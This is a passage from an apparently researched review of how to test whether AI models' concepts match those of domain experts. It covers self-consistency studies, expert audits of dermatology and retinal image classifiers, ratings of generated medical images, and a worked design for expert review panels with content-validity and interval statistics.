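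The researchers had both a middle and a hardest version of 30 of the original questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.3% on the middle versions and 81.7% on the hardest, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both. So the gap between knowing a rule and applying it persists in at least one recent model, but not in all. These scores can't be compared with the potemkin rates because the researchers kept only questions that a weaker model had answered wrongly. Another OpenAI model wrote the questions, which may have favoured GPT-6.1 Sol.

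Across all the questions, supplying the relevant facts raised accuracy on the middle versions to at least 83% for seven of the eight models. On the hardest versions, accuracy with the facts supplied ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, and also explaining how the rules related to one another added 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points. So some of the remaining errors came from not knowing which rule took priority, and knowing that is part of knowing where a concept's boundary lies.

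A model may also be able to identify which replies meet the experts' criterion without using that criterion in its own judgments. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) scored models' replies to simulated users in a mental health crisis against criteria written by clinicians. They paired replies that failed a criterion with replies that met it. They then asked the model that wrote the failed reply which of the two was better, without showing it the criterion. Separately, they showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it. The test covered 22 recent models and 3,922 failed criteria.

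When the failures are weighted by the clinicians' ratings of importance, 85.0% involved a criterion that the model could apply when shown it but didn't use in choosing the better reply. Only 4.1% involved a criterion that the model couldn't apply even when shown it. If the concept is "a good reply to someone in crisis", most of these failures look like a difference in standards.

That conclusion needs some caution. Models preferred the original alternative in 10.4% of cases, but this rose to 34.0% when the researchers used another model's reply as the alternative, so the models had partly been reacting to how the original was written. A model's preference between finished replies also doesn't explain why it left something out when writing its own.

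### Checking whether a model agrees with itself

Testing a model on its own examples needs no expert, so researchers can do it on a large scale. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) gives an early definition of consistency for such tests. A model is consistent if it produces an answer and then, given a second prompt, classifies that answer as correct.

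Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each of their 32 concepts, then asked each model to classify what it had written. The classifications contradicted the original labels in about 11% of cases, with rates from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The researchers take this as evidence that some models have conflicting versions of a concept.

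However, a model's consistency was a poor guide to its correctness. In game theory, Qwen2-VL gave inconsistent answers in only about 3% of cases, yet it failed all nine of the constrained generation tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was inconsistent about half the time but failed only 22% of those tasks, the lowest rate of any model tested. The two tests used different prompts and few examples, so this evidence is only suggestive.

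The researchers also used self-checking to estimate a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. When a model answered an exam question correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. They then had it introduce a subtle error into each answer and grade that version. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones, which they doubled to get a rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model grades its own wrong answer as correct.

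The figure does miss such cases, but it also counts things that aren't concept mismatches. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the father's grandfather of one and the mother's grandfather of the other were brothers, but then marked the answer wrong. A model with the right concept of cousins could make this mistake by miscounting a generation. A model may also fail to introduce a real error when asked to, and then rightly grade the answer as correct. The 31% therefore measures how often the procedure went wrong somewhere. Doubling it to 0.62 goes beyond what the researchers observed, so the result is not a lower bound on how often models misunderstand concepts.

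### Consistency and medical mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the method to ten models and to 491 concepts taken from questions in five benchmarks. Most of the models were newer, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In some of the twelve tests, the model wrote an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then judged it. In others, it altered a multiple-choice question so that a different answer became correct and then tried to solve the altered question, or it gave a right answer with deliberately faulty reasoning and then had to recognise the fault.

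They corrected each score for chance. If C is the share of cases in which the model agrees with itself and p is the share expected from guessing, the score is

(C − p)/(1 − p),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The average score was 0.89 for instances and 0.67 for non-instances, or roughly 94% and 83% agreement before the correction. When models had to recognise that their own reasoning was incomplete, they did no better than chance.

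Random variation explains little of the disagreement. The researchers ran 200 cases five times each, and on average 92.3% of runs gave the most common result for that case. Disagreements were only about 6 percentage points less repeatable than agreements.

They then compared self-consistency with performance on MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed that a model's answer was mistaken. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model reproduced those mistakes, taking into account its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged 90%. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. They estimated that a model with a consistency score 0.3 higher would have about 1.4 times the odds of reproducing a mistake, so a rate of 30% would become about 37%.

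Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistency in systems that check their own work. The evidence for a general rule is thin. More consistent models made more mistakes, but a single model was no more likely to make mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently (p = 0.66). The comparison therefore rests on ten models, and after accounting for this, the evidence for a link between consistency and mistakes is only moderately strong (p = 0.036).

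The link also weakens considerably without the test of incomplete reasoning. The researchers connect this test to models that give roughly the right medical advice but omit warnings. But a model passes the test by noticing that its reasoning is incomplete, so it is unclear why passing should be associated with omitting warnings.

A tendency to say yes could also inflate the scores. In ten of the twelve tests, the consistent answer to the second question is "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would get full marks on those ten. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

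### Why self-agreement can't replace an expert's verdict

Even if the medical result were a coincidence, self-agreement would still be the wrong measure of whether a concept is correct. A model whose concept of a haiku is three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and which counts well, will write poems of that form and accept every one, so its self-agreement will be perfect. If a model with the same concept counted badly, improving its counting would raise its self-agreement but make its haikus wrong more often.

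Testing more of the model's own examples doesn't help, because they all come from the concept under test. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that generation and judgment should agree over the whole set of candidate answers, including those the model didn't produce. Checking this would show, for example, whether a model accepts 5-7-5 poems that it would never write. But someone outside the model has to determine that those poems are haikus and the 5-8-5 ones are not. Training a model to generate answers that match its own judgments, as in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), has the same limit, because the judgments may be wrong.

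## What have domain experts found in generated examples?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors have examined altered photographs and X-rays to learn what image classifiers respond to. They found that the classifiers use many of the signs doctors use, but also respond to features such as hair, lighting and eyeliner. Doctors have also judged pictures of diseases made by general-purpose image generators, and in a 2025 study they rejected most of the pictures.

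### Two dermatologists and five classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues had two dermatologists examine counterfactual pairs, in which a generator had altered a photograph of a skin lesion in two ways, so that a classifier called one version benign and the other malignant. They audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the same data
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier, a later version of which gained approval in Europe
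- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two phone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, an imitation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

They ran each classifier on ordinary photographs and on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. This required ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type.

The researchers discarded pairs that failed to change the classifier's answer or had visible artefacts. They kept an original image only if it gave a usable pair for every classifier, so all five classifiers had pairs made from the same 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs, 960 pairs in total. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour to review, so reviewing them all would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

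The dermatologists worked independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image it had called malignant. They chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed every difference they noticed and said which image had more of it. For the first 100 pairs they used their own words, so they were not limited to attributes that somebody already suspected. The researchers then merged similar phrases, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into a list that the dermatologists could choose from and add to.

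The blinding was especially important because the reviewers had a stake in the study. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) credits the image analysis to two of the study's authors.

### Dark pigment, pink skin and hair

The most common difference for every classifier and both image types was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Dermatologists also associate darker lesions with melanoma. The table compares the main differences with their use in diagnosis.

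| Difference | Do dermatologists use it to diagnose melanoma? | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Yes | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Yes | Usually more malignant |
| Irregular network of pigmented lines | Yes | More malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Yes | More malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC |
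| Pinker surrounding skin | No | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma |
| More hair on surrounding skin | No | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on photographs |
| Deeper grooves in surrounding skin | No | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Darker surrounding skin | No | More malignant on photographs |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Not in any guideline | Depends on the classifier |

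The dermatologists noted pinker skin in up to 42% of a classifier's pairs. Unlike inflammation, the pink often covered the whole image evenly, which suggested a difference in lighting or in the camera's colour balance. When the researchers tinted 20,260 real dermoscopic images, pink tints made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the pairs had suggested. The largest average change for any tint was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scanoma might therefore overestimate the risk from a mole photographed under pinkish light.

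Two other ways of shifting the colour gave similar results, but three methods of changing the brightness of photographs gave conflicting ones. So it is still unclear whether the classifiers are responding to skin tone or lighting when the surrounding skin is darker. Either could disadvantage patients with dark skin, because poor lighting can affect photographs of dark skin more than others.

The review can show that a classifier responds to an attribute, but not how it came to do so. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes pushed a classifier's prediction for a photograph toward malignant, but not why it usually had the opposite effect for dermoscopic images. Checking her suggestion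 would require access to the training data.

The brown spots show that experts can be too quick to call an attribute irrelevant. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma mentions them, but they can be a sign of sun damage. DeGrave cites later research that found sun-damaged skin more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. A classifier that treats the spots as a warning may be using real information that dermatologists had overlooked.

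The frequencies don't measure how much each attribute matters to a classifier, because they also depend on how many images the attribute applies to, what the generator can easily draw, and what a dermatologist happens to notice. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an attribute's effect, but not on how often it appeared. Generators of this kind are also poor at making large changes in shape, so the audit may have missed classifiers' reliance on lesion size, which dermatologists do consider.

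### Agreement is different from accuracy

The dermatologists' choice of the more suspicious image in each pair gives an overall measure of their agreement with each classifier. DeGrave and colleagues report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected by chance. With two images in random order, pₑ is about 0.5. A dermatologist who agreed with a classifier on 80 pairs out of 100 would have a kappa of 0.6, and one who agreed on 40 would have a kappa of −0.2.

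The researchers published the kappas as a bar chart, without exact figures. Agreement was generally good, but ModelDerm's kappa was negative on dermoscopic images, meaning that the dermatologists tended to choose the image it had classified as benign. ModelDerm's agreement with the dermatologists was also poor on ordinary photographs, the only kind it was trained on, so unfamiliar input may not fully explain the negative kappa.

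Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both image types but was not the most accurate classifier. SIIM-ISIC was the most accurate on ordinary photographs, although its training data contained none. A classifier can respond to the same signs as a dermatologist and still make many mistakes if it gives them the wrong weights. It can also gain accuracy from information that dermatologists don't use. The audit doesn't establish which of these explains the difference between Scanoma and SIIM-ISIC, but it shows that developers can't use accuracy as a stand-in for agreement with experts, or the reverse.

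A high kappa can also hide a classifier's use of a spurious attribute. Suppose the version that a classifier calls malignant has both a darker lesion and pinker skin. A dermatologist who chose it because of the lesion would count as fully agreeing with the classifier, even though the classifier was also responding to the pink. Scanoma had the best kappa but was still sensitive to pink tints and skin grooves, which showed up in the list of differences rather than in the choice between images.

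### Known, confounded or new

Dermatologists already know how to recognise a melanoma, but doctors don't normally try to tell from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) also audited classifiers for tasks like this. A doctor can't say whether an image is a good example of a smoker's retina, so a panel instead tried to explain each attribute that affected the classifier.

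The study covered eight tasks. Three used photographs of the front of the eye (cataract, low haemoglobin and high blood sugar), three used photographs of the retina (smoking, high blood pressure and sex), and two used chest X-rays (abnormality and race). The researchers trained a generator, StylEx, which can change one attribute of an image at a time. For each classifier, they tested 3,904 of StylEx's internal settings on 1,000 images and kept the roughly ten that most often changed the prediction substantially. Reviewers see each change separately, so a striking one is less likely to distract them from a subtle one.

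The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist (an ophthalmologist for the eye images, a radiologist for the X-rays). The specialist described what had changed in the image, and the whole panel discussed why the change might help the classifier. Six panel members also wrote the paper. The panel knew what each classifier was predicting and settled its interpretation by discussion, so there are no independent verdicts from which to calculate agreement.

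*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024), a summary of the same study, lists the panel's four categories of associations: those already known, those in the medical literature that could warrant further statistical checks, new ones, and those that probably reflect confounding or other bias. Confounding means that a third factor links the attribute to the condition.

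An attribute counted as known if doctors already used it or earlier studies had reported it. For example, the cataract classifier responded to pale spokes in the lens, a standard sign of one type of cataract. The smoking classifier responded to wider veins in the retina, which researchers had already linked to smoking. These cases also helped check the method, since a generator that missed the spokes could hardly be trusted to reveal less obvious attributes.

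The panel suspected confounding when it could explain an attribute without reference to the disease. For example, thicker eyeliner raised the classifier's predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Women are more likely to wear eyeliner, and those of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin. The researchers had trained the same classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner affected that prediction too, which supports the panel's explanation.

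Some explanations depended on how the data were collected. The classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to the exposure of the image, perhaps because hospitals often X-ray sicker patients in bed with portable machines, which produce images of more variable quality. Lang and colleagues describe the effect as overexposure in one passage and underexposure in another. In another case, a pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar, even though the ring is more common in older people, who tend to have higher blood sugar. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme for people with diabetes. The panel suggested that the programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

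An expert's explanation can be plausible and still predict the wrong result. The race classifier was less likely to classify a patient as Black when the collarbones appeared higher in the image. The panel would have expected the opposite, because collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays and Black patients in the United States are admitted to hospital more often. A second explanation, based on curvature of the spine, also predicted the opposite. The researchers then found that, in the dataset, White patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays than of the standing ones, which fits the classifier's behaviour. The panel still wanted further investigation.

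An attribute needed a plausible biological explanation to count as new, but it did not need to be confirmed. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted chance of high blood sugar. Earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, so the panel thought the pallor might be a subtle sign of gland disease. It also listed makeup and irritants as possible causes. The researchers did not test whether people with high blood sugar really have paler eyelids.

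The eyelid finding also comes from the blood-sugar classifier, the weakest of the eight. The researchers wanted classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Four of the eight fell below 0.8, and the blood-sugar classifier had an AUC of only 0.70, so the panel may have been explaining a weak signal.

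The main text presents selected attributes, so it shows what such a panel can find but not how often it succeeds. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could sometimes see a change they could not describe or explain.

### What heatmaps and accuracy figures had missed

Researchers usually find out what an image classifier relies on by making a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that most influence its output. DeGrave made three kinds of saliency map for the SIIM-ISIC classifier. They suggested only that the classifier might be relying on the lesion, and not all three showed this clearly. Counterfactual pairs made from the same images showed that additional colours, redness, darker pigment and a blue-white veil each tended to shift the classifier's output towards malignant.

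A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a classifier, but not which features in those parts matter. Su-In Lee, who supervised the melanoma audit, says in *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, that such maps are often sufficient. They work less well in dermatology, where the relevant colours and textures can overlap in the same place. The eye photographs pose a similar problem, because pallor and eyeliner both appear on the eyelid. Heatmaps for the two could look much alike, although only pallor may be a sign of disease. A heatmap would work better for a ruler beside a melanoma, because the ruler occupies a separate part of the image.

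All five melanoma classifiers did poorly on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, none of which they had trained on. The photographs covered a wide range of skin tones and included rare conditions. The accuracy figures didn't show why the classifiers did poorly, but the dermatologists' review suggested possible causes that a developer could investigate, such as sensitivity to lighting and to the colour of the surrounding skin.

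A good score can be just as uninformative. The haemoglobin classifier had an AUC of 0.79, and eyeliner may have contributed to it.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whereas the dermatologists could tell reasonable mistakes from strange ones. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant because of its dark pigment and irregular network of lines. The dermatologists on the research team said they would have biopsied that lesion. Scanoma made the same mistake with another harmless lesion, partly because the surrounding skin lacked a prominent net-like texture. A developer might accept the first mistake as reasonable caution, but would want to correct the second.

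These findings may not apply to newer classifiers. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports that, on 1,117 cases, an early neural network was right 56.7% of the time and a newer foundation model 72.2%. Physicians with more than ten years of experience were right 74.2% of the time. The newer model's higher accuracy doesn't show whether it relies less on lighting and hair or still relies on them but uses the recognised signs better.

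### Diseases drawn on request

Anyone can ask a text-to-image model for a picture of a disease without training a special generator. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* reports that artificial pictures of patients already appear in scientific publications and teaching materials, so students could learn a model's mistakes from them.

A generated picture can look like a real medical image without showing the right disease. *Medical domain knowledge in domain-agnostic generative AI* (2022) rated style and content separately for pictures from GLIDE, an early OpenAI image generator. A trainee pathologist, a radiologist and an internist each saw four pictures for each of 274 prompts and rated the best of the four from 0 to 4. For images of tissue under a microscope, the median score was 3 for style but 2 for content. Because the reviewers rated only the best of four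 pictures, a user who asked for one might get a worse result than these scores suggest.

Newer generators produce much more realistic images, so style is now an even less useful guide to content. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists who viewed X-rays one at a time detected few of the artificial ones. This test can't establish whether the artificial X-rays showed the intended diseases correctly.

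A study published in 2025 tested whether more recent models show the right disease. Lucie Joerg and colleagues asked four models for photographs of people with 20 common skin conditions and collected 4,000 pictures in June and July 2024, according to Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color*. In a blinded review, two dermatology residents rated only 15% of a random sample of 200 pictures as accurate. The table lists these ratings beside the share of each model's pictures that showed dark skin.

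| Model | Pictures rated accurate | Pictures showing dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 0.94% | 38.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 22% | 6.0% |
| Midjourney | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Stable Diffusion | 22.5% | 8.7% |

Firefly was the only one of the four models whose range of skin tones matched the US population, but it was by far the worst at showing the diseases. Reviewers who knew the diseases saw that almost none of its pictures showed the right one. A reviewer without medical training could have checked the skin tones but not the diseases, and so could have concluded that Firefly was the best model.

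The sample had only 200 pictures, so a rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 21%. Each model contributed about 50 pictures, so Firefly's 0.94% is probably a single favourable rating out of about 100. The differences among the other three models could easily be due to chance, but Firefly's low score probably isn't. Newer image models may do better.

The residents might also have failed to recognise some of these conditions in real photographs, but the reported results don't include a test on real ones. In the study covered by HealthDay, physicians correctly diagnosed about 66% of real cases. Those were different images and conditions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the generated pictures were poor. *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography* includes a baseline from real images. Five radiologists sorted 103 real X-rays into three abnormalities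 and "no findings", then did the same with generated ones.

Even with a baseline, the ratings can't separate a wrong concept of psoriasis from poor drawing, because the residents' verdicts count both as failures.

The skin-tone results concern a different kind of error, which no expert could detect from a single picture. A picture of eczema on light skin is a good example of eczema, so the error is visible only across many pictures, when nearly all of them show light skin. The US population is a rough standard for comparison because some diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Melanoma, for instance, is much more common in people with light skin, so a model whose melanoma pictures matched the census would show too many patients with dark skin. A better test would compare the skin tones in pictures of each disease with those of the people who have it.

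## How should an expert review be set up?

The dermatology residents who rejected most of the generated skin pictures had no real photographs for comparison, and their verdicts did not distinguish pictures of the wrong disease from badly drawn ones. A researcher can avoid both problems by planning the review before generating any examples. For instance, psychologists might review a model's concept of the sunk cost fallacy.

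### Write the rule and the hard cases first

Before anyone sees the model's examples, two or three experts should write down the rule they would use to judge them. For the sunk cost fallacy, the rule might be that people commit it when they continue with something because of what they have already spent and can't recover, even though they would be better off stopping.

The experts should also list cases that are hard to judge. A student who no longer wants her degree may be right to finish it if only one term remains. A company that keeps an unprofitable contract to avoid a cancellation fee is responding to a future cost, not a sunk one. For each case, the experts record a verdict or note that they couldn't agree.

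Experts who write their rule for judging examples after reading them might adjust it to fit what they have read. A written rule also lets the researcher check whether a later rejection follows from the rule or only from an expert's taste. If the experts can't agree on a rule, it is better to find out before paying for hundreds of verdicts.

### Mix four kinds of item

| Items | Number | What the experts' verdicts show |
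|---|---|---|
| Model-made instances | 60 | How often the model's instances fall outside the experts' concept |
| Model-made non-instances | 20 | Whether the model excludes cases the experts would include |
| Near-boundary pairs | 20 pairs | Whether the model draws the line where the experts do |
| Human-made instances | 30 | How often the experts reject examples that other experts wrote |

The 150 items would take each expert about five hours at two minutes per item. If every item were meant as an instance of the concept, an expert could accept them all without reading closely, and the model would get a perfect score.

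The two stories in a near-boundary pair differ by a small edit that changes the model's answer. The researcher should run the model on both stories to confirm the change, and should place them far apart in the review. An expert who saw them side by side could assume that one was an instance of the concept and choose by elimination, as participants did in the picking tests.

The human-made instances provide a baseline. If the experts reject 6 of the 60 model-made instances and 2 of the 30 human-made ones, the rates are 10% and 7%, which is no evidence that the model does worse. The researcher can also ask the model to classify the human-made instances to see which ones it misses. The people who write the human-made instances should not review them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI fiction described below, followed the same rule.

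The researcher should show experts the model's examples without first picking out the good ones. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, an AI system generated 60 questionnaire items, and an automatic procedure cut them to 28 before ten experts saw any. That is sensible when the goal is a good questionnaire, but the experts' ratings of the remaining 28 can't show how often the system writes a bad item.

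### Hide the origin and shuffle

Experts may judge a story more harshly if they know a machine wrote it. For this reason, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) never told its 28 expert and 131 lay judges which texts came from an AI. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* compared ratings of exam questions by their real origin and, separately, by their labeled origin. This design can measure the bias directly.

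Hiding the origin can work even with experienced reviewers. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators guessed correctly whether ChatGPT or an educator had written a question only 51.4% of the time. But those ChatGPT questions had been refined and screened. Polishing the model's stories until they blend in could remove the mistakes the experts are supposed to find. It is safer to change only the formatting, and to give the human writers the same prompts as the model so that the stories have similar lengths and settings. At the end, the experts can guess the origin of a few items. If they are right much more than half the time, the researcher should report that the blinding failed.

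Each expert should get the items in a different random order. Experts may get tired or stricter as they go, and with a fixed order this would always affect the same items. The two dermatologists who reviewed the melanoma classifiers worked independently on shuffled, blinded images.

### Ask for a description, then a verdict

Experts reviewing a feature should study its activating examples and describe in their own words what these have in common before they read the machine-written description. An expert who has already read "references to coffee" will look for coffee and may overlook an example that mentions a coffin instead.

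For generated stories, the researcher can similarly ask experts what reasoning mistake, if any, the character makes, and name the concept only after they answer. This works only if the review covers several concepts, because otherwise the experts will know the expected answer after a few items. If they keep describing the model's "sunk cost" stories as overconfidence, the researcher learns which concept they see in the stories instead, which a simple rejection would not show.

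The expert then gives a verdict (instance, not an instance, or can't tell) and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used such ratings to distinguish ambiguous features, which people described differently and with little confidence, from features that people confidently misread. The verdicts should not be weighted by confidence, since confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in that study.

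For each rejection, the expert also chooses a reason from a short list:

- The story breaks the written rule.
- The idea is right, but the story contradicts itself or gets a figure wrong.
- The story ignores a condition in the prompt.
- The story leaves out something the expert needs to know.
- Another reason, which the expert writes out.

Only the first reason points directly to a different concept. *Generation of Kazakhstan's unified national testing variants using AI*, a study of AI-written questions for the country's university entrance test, shows how much the reasons can add. The reviewers recommended 97.5% of 200 questions, but 47% needed corrections first. The most common problem was the wrong level of difficulty (19.9% of all questions), followed by wording (17.5%) and factual content (11.6%). The rejection and correction rates alone would not show that fewer than a quarter of the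 flawed questions had problems with their content.

### Include known answers and a control

A few items should have answers that nobody disputes, such as a textbook case of the sunk cost fallacy and a story with no past spending in it, to check that reviewers understand the task and are paying attention. Colin and colleagues kept only participants who got at least four of six practice trials right, answered all four attention checks correctly, and took a normal amount of time, which excluded about one in seven.

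They had set these criteria in advance, which matters because a researcher who decides on exclusions after seeing the verdicts can drop the people who disagree, even unintentionally. With only three psychologists, excluding one removes a third of the panel. An expert who rejects a textbook case may also have a good reason, so it makes sense to ask for it before excluding anyone.

The review also needs a control that removes the information experts need to judge a story, like the control that exposed guessing by elimination in the picking tests. For sunk cost, the researcher could take 40 stories that are new to the experts, half of them instances, and delete the sentence that gives the character's reason for continuing. Experts who have to guess should then be right about 20 times. If they are right 26 times or more, which happens only 4% of the time by luck, they are probably using another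 clue. Perhaps the instances are longer or always mention money. In that case, some of the verdicts on complete stories may rest on the same clue.

### Decide who can judge what

Trained and untrained readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected judgements from 28 people with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing. The others preferred the AI's writing overall, choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons depending on the model.

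The trained readers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 for writing quality against 0.08 for the general readers. Tastes differ, so low agreement doesn't make the general readers wrong, but it does mean that a small group of them could not represent a shared standard. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers an explanation for the different verdicts. It found that a group made up largely of lay readers gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, while a group made up mostly of experts gave more weight to style and to how a text develops its theme. A lay rater might therefore accept a clear, lively story about a bad investment without noticing that the character had good reasons to continue.

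Domain experts are needed to write the rule, give verdicts on specialised concepts, judge the near-boundary pairs and choose the reasons for rejection. Lay raters can check whether a story includes a required word, count syllables, find duplicates, or record the skin tones in a set of pictures. They can also give verdicts on everyday concepts such as "dog", because the test is whether the model's concept matches the one ordinary people use. If it is unclear whether lay raters can replace experts, the researcher can check whether the two groups agree on the experts' list of hard cases. Agreement on textbook cases would not be enough, since almost anyone can recognise those.

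### What test makers can teach

People who write exams and questionnaires have long asked experts to vet each item. They call the result content validity, meaning that the items cover what the test is supposed to measure. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed that each expert on a panel rate an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If nₑ of N experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

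CVR = (nₑ − N/2)/(N/2).

In a review of generated examples, nₑ would be the number of experts who call the item an instance. The ratio would be −1 if no experts do, 0 if half do, 0.6 if 8 out of 10 do and 1 if all do.

Lawshe also published cut-offs. Each is the lowest ratio that a panel tossing coins would reach no more than 5% of the time. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated them exactly:

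| Panel size | Experts who must agree | Lowest acceptable CVR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 |

A panel of 11 can therefore tolerate two dissenters, while a panel of 10 can tolerate only one.

Researchers often get these cut-offs wrong. *Recalculation of the critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) offered a new table, but Ayre and Scally found that Wilson and colleagues had misinterpreted the output of a spreadsheet function, so their table requires one expert too few at every panel size. It accepts 11 out of 15, a result that coin-tossing would match or exceed 5.9% of the time. Alqahtani's software package *contentValidity*, from June 2026, still uses the 2012 values and labels them as corrected.

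*Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (2026) cites Ayre and Scally for a cut-off of 0.49 with a panel of five that included ChatGPT, but their table requires all five to agree. A cut-off of 0.49 is about right for 15 experts by an older approximation. With five, it lets through any item that four accept, and if each panellist decided by coin toss, at least four would accept an item 19% of the time.

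Even the correct cut-offs set a low standard. If 26 of 40 psychologists call a story an instance of the concept and 14 don't, the result passes the test against chance, but the story is still disputed.

Another common measure, the content validity index, is the share of experts who rate an item as relevant. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, recommend a minimum of 0.78 and note that the index does not correct for chance agreement. An item rated relevant by four of five experts would pass at 0.80, but Ayre and Scally's table would require all five. With very small panels, the index can take only a few values. *AI Empathy as a Human Disposition in Generative AI Interaction* had three experts and kept items that two of them accepted. The paper acknowledges that a panel this small is usually expected to be unanimous, and it uses its threshold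 only to screen items.

There are also two ways to calculate the index for a whole set of items. One averages the items' scores, and the other takes the share of items that every expert accepted. *The content validity index* (Polit and Beck, 2006) found that researchers often didn't say which they had used. In the study of trust in AI health advice, the average was 0.90, which the researchers considered acceptable, but the share with unanimous approval was only 0.45. After they deleted the weaker items, the figures rose to 0.99 and 0.90.

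The researcher should keep all the rejected items and report how many experts accepted each one. Deleting weak items improves a questionnaire, but in a review of a model's concept, the rejected items are the main evidence.

Coverage is the more useful idea to borrow. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that a test has content validity only if it represents the whole of what it is meant to measure, and that researchers rarely check this for model-written items. After giving their verdicts, the psychologists could look at the model's 60 instances together and list the kinds of sunk cost that are missing. If every story is about money and none is about years spent on a failing relationship, the model may have a narrower concept than theirs, or it may favour familiar examples. The researcher can find out which by asking the model to classify a few stories of the missing kind.

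### How much 60 verdicts can show

Suppose the experts reject 6 of the 60 model-made instances. The observed rate is 10%, but another 60 instances would probably give a different rate. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 2.4% to 17.6%. It relies on an approximation that works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If the experts had rejected none, the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that the model never makes mistakes.

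Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several alternatives on simulated data. Even with 100 items, the textbook "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and has nothing to do with the 2012 cut-offs:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

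For 6 rejections in 60 examples, this gives a range from 4.7% to 20.1%. With no rejections in 60, the true rate may still be about 5%, since a model that gets one example in twenty wrong has a 4.6% chance of producing 60 good ones in a row.

These calculations assume that the 60 items are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the researcher used 12 prompts and took five stories from each. If the model misunderstands the prompt about medical treatment, all five medical stories may be wrong in the same way. The design effect measures how much this clustering inflates the variance:

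1 + (m − 1)ρ,

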